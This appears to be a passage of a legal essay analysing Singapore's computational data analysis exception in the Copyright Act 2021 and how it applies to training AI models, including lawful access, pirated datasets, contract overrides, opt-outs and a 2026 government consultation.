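The WIPO committee did hear about mining in November 2016, in a separate discussion of libraries and archives. According to WIPO's *Report* (2017), the European Union's delegation said that its proposed mining exception needed to deal expressly with contracts, because its users would often be working with licensed material. The United States was concerned about laws that would nullify private contracts, and argued that a contract could also permit more than an exception did. Singapore's legislators also had to decide whether contracts could override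 an exception when they wrote the computational data analysis exception into the Copyright Act 2021.

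## When does Singapore law allow copyrighted works to be used to train AI?

Seng's closest work on this question is "The Inferences from LLMs and Copyright", a joint research project of NUS and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In their message for TRAIL's 2024 review, he and David Tan said the project analysed how using copyrighted works affects the training of large language models. They expected to present some of the centre's research results in 2025, but TRAIL's list of publications for that year includes nothing from the project.

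Under the Copyright Act 2021, a developer in Singapore may copy whole works to train a model, even for profit and without the owners' consent, if it had lawful access to the works and uses the copies only for computational analysis. Singapore has little copyright litigation, so debate about the rule's limits mostly concerns its wording and the government's statements about it.

### Why fair use was not enough

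Singapore already had fair use when the government began consulting on text and data mining in 2016. According to Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore*, fair use seemed too unpredictable for such mining. A software industry representative pointed out in Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright Act 2021 a game changer* that very few Singapore cases showed how far fair use went. The government's 2019 copyright review, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, called mining and its applications "crucial to fuelling economic growth".

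*Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (Singapore Academy of Law, 2026) quotes Edwin Tong, then Second Minister for Law, who told Parliament in September 2021 that people could rely on the new exception to train an AI program in both commercial and non-commercial settings. ChatGPT appeared about a year after the Act came into force.

A developer that fails one of the exception's conditions can still argue fair use. According to Chambers' *Beware the Minefield of Intellectual Property Law*, a court would probably ask whether the use was fair and sufficiently "transformative", meaning broadly that it gave the work a new purpose or character. The developer would then face the uncertainty that the exception was meant to remove.

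### What sections 243 and 244 allow

Section 243 gives two examples of computational data analysis. One is using a program to extract and analyse information in a work, as when a researcher counts how often newspapers mention dengue fever. The other is using a work "as an example of a type of information or data" to make a program better at handling that type. The Act illustrates this with using images to train a program to recognise images. The Academy thinks other kinds of analysis could also qualify, because the definition begins with "includes".

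Section 244 permits copying on five conditions:

- The developer makes the copy in order to analyse the work or prepare it for analysis.
- It does not use the copy for anything else.
- It supplies the copy only to people who are verifying its results or collaborating with it on related research or study.
- It has lawful access to the version from which it makes the copy.
- That version is not an infringing copy, unless the developer did not know this or needs infringing copies for a purpose that the government has prescribed.

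Nothing in the list excludes commercial use, whereas the equivalent British exception covers only non-commercial research. Permission to copy includes permission to store the copy.

A bank with no machine-learning staff may copy an archive of news articles, but under the rule on supply it is unclear whether the bank may send the copies to a consultant for analysis. The bank could argue that the two are collaborating on research. But the exception refers to analysis by the person who made the copies, and here the consultant does most of the analysis. The Academy recommends an amendment that would let a business supply copies to someone analysing them on its behalf.

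Section 187 voids any contract term to the extent that it directly or indirectly excludes or restricts the exception. Section 188 stops owners from avoiding this by choosing foreign law to govern the contract. Tong explained that contracts could otherwise drastically reduce or remove the benefit of the exception. Parliament let parties modify many other permitted uses by reasonable agreement.

The exception covers foreign works that have copyright in Singapore, but only for copying that takes place there. A company could train a model in Singapore on a French novel and rely on section 244 if the publisher sued it in Singapore. If a French court had enough connection with the dispute to hear it, the company probably could not use section 244 as a defence there.

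### Three sources of training data

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a novel from a bookshop and scans it to train a language model. It has lawful access, the shop's copy is genuine, and the Act sets no limit on how much of the book it may copy. Chee (2026), in *No need to destroy books in Singapore to legally use them*, reports that lawyers consider this permissible. Some companies abroad have cut up, scanned and shredded printed books in the hope of strengthening a fair use defence, and one US court found that Anthropic's destructive scanning was fair use. The Singapore company can keep the novel after scanning it, but it cannot put the scans online for people to read, because that would be a different purpose from training the model.

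Next, the company wants an article behind a newspaper's paywall. If it bypasses the paywall, it does not have lawful access and loses the exception. If it subscribes, the newspaper cannot rely on a term that forbids computational data analysis or allows it only for non-commercial purposes. A term requiring written permission for any copying may also be void, since it indirectly restricts what section 244 allows. Access must be lawful at the time of copying, so if the company lawfully copied the article while it was free, it may still analyse that copy after the newspaper puts up a paywall.

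The newspaper has more power over how subscribers reach its articles. It might prohibit them from entering non-public parts of the site, or from using software that overloads its servers. The Act gives breach of a database's terms of use as an illustration of unlawful access, unless section 187 makes those terms void. But the Academy doubts that the illustration is enough to make such a breach unlawful. Singapore's courts have held that an illustration cannot widen the rule it illustrates, and breaking a contract is not ordinarily "unlawful", because a party may choose to break a promise and pay damages.

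The Academy therefore recommends that the Act expressly treat access in breach of an enforceable contract term as unlawful. The Ministry of Law is wary of reading "unlawful" to mean only criminal conduct, which would greatly weaken the safeguard. It has asked whether the courts, Parliament or official guidance should clarify the point.

Even after an amendment, it would be hard to distinguish restrictions on access from restrictions on use. Every restriction on access makes copying harder, so almost any contract term limiting access could be an indirect restriction on the exception. The distinction also affects what copyright owners can charge. The government says they may charge for access to works for AI training, but if an ordinary subscriber later trains a model on the articles, a term demanding a further fee looks open to challenge under section 187.

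Finally, the company downloads a dataset of books from a pirate site. If it knows that the books are infringing copies, it cannot use the exception unless a prescribed purpose applies. If it does not know, it may have a defence, but if the site is flagrantly infringing, it must also show that it could not reasonably have known this about the site. That would be difficult to show for a well-known pirate library. The company's case would be stronger if it had obtained the books from a reputable supplier that hid their origin.

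Creative First, a website that argues for creators' rights, calls the rule on knowledge a loophole for people who did not try very hard to find out. The criticism has some force for datasets that pass through several hands, where a developer may prefer not to ask, but less for notorious sites. Creative First also objects to the rule on prescribed purposes, under which even a developer that knows it is using pirated works could qualify.

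### The exception beside those in Seng's studies

Seng has not applied his typology to computational data analysis, but his questions about who may do what, and on which terms, are useful for comparing the new exception with the older ones.

| Question | Singapore's data analysis exception |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Anyone, including a company |
| For what purpose? | Computational data analysis, commercial or not |
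| Which material? | All copyright works and recordings of protected performances |
| Which acts? | Copying, storage and limited sharing |
| How much? | No limit, so whole works |
| Is payment due? | No, apart from any price for access |
| Can a contract override it? | No, though breach of some access terms may rule it out |
| May users bypass a digital lock? | No |

Singapore's exception is broader than most of the educational rules in the earlier examples. It lets an AI company copy a whole work, while a teacher in Nepal may copy only a short part. In Tonga, owners can stop the photocopying exception from applying by offering a collective licence, but a developer in Singapore may ignore an offer of a licence if it already has lawful access to the work. Singapore's exception does strictly limit where the work may come from and who else may receive the copy.

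### Does the definition cover generative AI?

Tong's speech also contains the best argument against applying the exception to generative AI. He said that computational data analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expressive nature, so it does not harm owners' commercial interests. But a language model learns from an author's choice of words, their order and the grammar that connects them, which are how authors express themselves.

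One argument is that AI training uses copyrighted works only as raw material, not really for their expression. *With AI, Singapore puts the right in copyright*, an opinion article in Asia IP, points out that developers break text into tokens, which are small machine-readable units, and look for statistical patterns across a vast dataset.

The Academy gives a stronger answer, accepting that training may use expression but arguing that section 243 allows it. A program may need a picture's expressive features to learn to recognise that type of picture, and removing the protected elements from a novel before analysing it would be impractical. Singapore's courts cannot use a minister's speech to override clear statutory words. The Ministry of Law agrees that the exception covers generative AI, and adds that courts should read a statute in light of technology that appeared after Parliament passed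 it.

The wording therefore favours developers, although the government's view does not bind a court. The policy justification is weaker. Tong reasoned that analysis would not harm copyright owners because it does not use their expression. That reasoning fails if generative training does use their expression, and the Ministry of Law acknowledges that AI output increasingly substitutes for existing works.

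Other critics rely on the purpose limit, arguing that a developer copies works for a generative model partly to produce new output, and not only for analysis. The Ministry of Law replies that the limit concerns what the developer does with the copies during training, not what people later do with the finished model. Without a distinction like this, the exception would cover very little machine learning, since developers nearly always train a model in order to use it.

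The lawyer Jeffrey Lim has asked whether turning a text into tokens creates an adaptation of it, which section 244 does not expressly permit. The Academy doubts that a list of tokens is a translation of a book. It also suggests that an adaptation would itself have to be a work, and that tokens would not qualify because software makes them without a human author. If so, the same human authorship requirement that denies copyright to much AI output would protect the company that trained the system.

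### Model weights and infringing output

Section 244 lets a developer store the works it copied. But if the finished model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, were themselves a copy of those works, a developer that gave the model to customers might breach the rule on supply.

An English court rejected a similar argument about the image generator Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that a Singapore court might follow the decision, because weights do not reproduce the images in material form. However, Singapore's definition of an "article" is open-ended, so copyright owners could argue for a different result.

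The exception does not protect infringing output. The Ministry of Law says that if a user asks for a passage from a novel and the model reproduces a substantial part of the novel, the user, the developer or the company offering the service could be liable, depending on the facts. Imitating only the novel's general style would not infringe. A company may also be liable for authorising someone else's infringement. The Court of Appeal considers how much control the company had, its relationship with the infringer, what it knew or should have known about the infringement, and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent it.

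A developer can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the training data, which makes memorisation less likely, or by filtering output that resembles known works. In *Kadrey v Meta* (2025), Meta's safeguards kept its model from producing more than 50 tokens from the claimants' books, which contributed to a US court's finding of fair use. The Academy opposes making such safeguards a condition of the Singapore exception. It argues that owners can already sue over infringing output, that new technology would soon make any detailed rule outdated, and that small developers would bear a disproportionate cost.

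That is a reasonable case against writing particular filters into the Act. It is less reassuring for an author with little money, who would have to find the infringing output and pay for a lawsuit. The Ministry of Law has asked how to allocate liability among developers, service providers and users, and whether the safeguards it expects should depend on a company's size.

### Should owners be able to opt out or demand payment?

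A copyright owner can keep works outside the exception by preventing developers from accessing them. But Oh Pin-Ping, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told Chee that works behind "lock and key" lose viewers. An illustrator who depends on a public portfolio to find clients may have no practical way to refuse the use of those works for AI training.

The copyright blogger Stephens, in *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, objects that section 187 makes matters worse by stopping owners from using contracts to prevent AI developers from taking their content for commercial gain without a licence. The government's reply, made by Tong, is that without section 187 owners could use standard terms to make the exception worthless. Both are right about the section's effect, but they disagree about whether developers should have this freedom.

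Machine-readable opt-outs are a compromise. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a site to avoid, but compliance is voluntary in Singapore. The European Union lets copyright owners use machine-readable means to reserve their rights against commercial data mining. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told Chee that people should be able to opt out easily.

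The Academy sees advantages in making these instructions legally binding. Owners could show their work to the public while refusing training, and a crawler can read a simple instruction more easily than a contract. But website operators might refuse all training by default. It would also be odd for Parliament to enforce a refusal in robots.txt when the same refusal in a contract would be void. The Ministry of Law wants technical measures to remain non-binding and has asked how to encourage developers to respect them.

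Walker also said that a duty to license every publicly available item would "end AI innovation". Negotiating with millions of owners individually would be impractical. In Asia IP's *IP Week at SG*, Anita Huss-Ekerhult of the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organizations replies that collective licensing bodies already represent many creators at once and could do the same for AI. These bodies could make licensing practical, but they would not give Singapore's creators much bargaining power. A developer that can lawfully view and copy a work for free has little reason to pay for a licence, unless it also wants better-organised data, material behind a paywall, or permission for uses beyond training.

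Digital locks are the strongest protection owners have. Technology companies asked the government to let them bypass locks for computational data analysis, and it declined. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the government thought that allowing this would undermine the lawful access condition and discourage a market in licences for training data. Developers can still disregard a contract that forbids training, but they cannot bypass a password that prevents access. The refusal also favours publishers who can afford a paywall over individuals who post their work openly.

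### The 2026 consultation

In its consultation, the Ministry of Law treats the exception as settled and seeks only targeted refinements. On training, it asks which present and future uses would benefit, and whether the Act needs further statements or illustrations to clarify its scope. It also asks how owners control access, whether it is clear when a developer may disregard those controls, and how the government could support voluntary technical measures. It does not ask whether to repeal the exception, require payment, or permit the outsourcing that the Academy recommended.

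EconoTimes' *Singapore Reviews AI Copyright Rules as Artists Set Limits on Their Work* (2026), published on 1 November, gave the closing date as 5 November instead of 22 October, which suggests the government extended the deadline.
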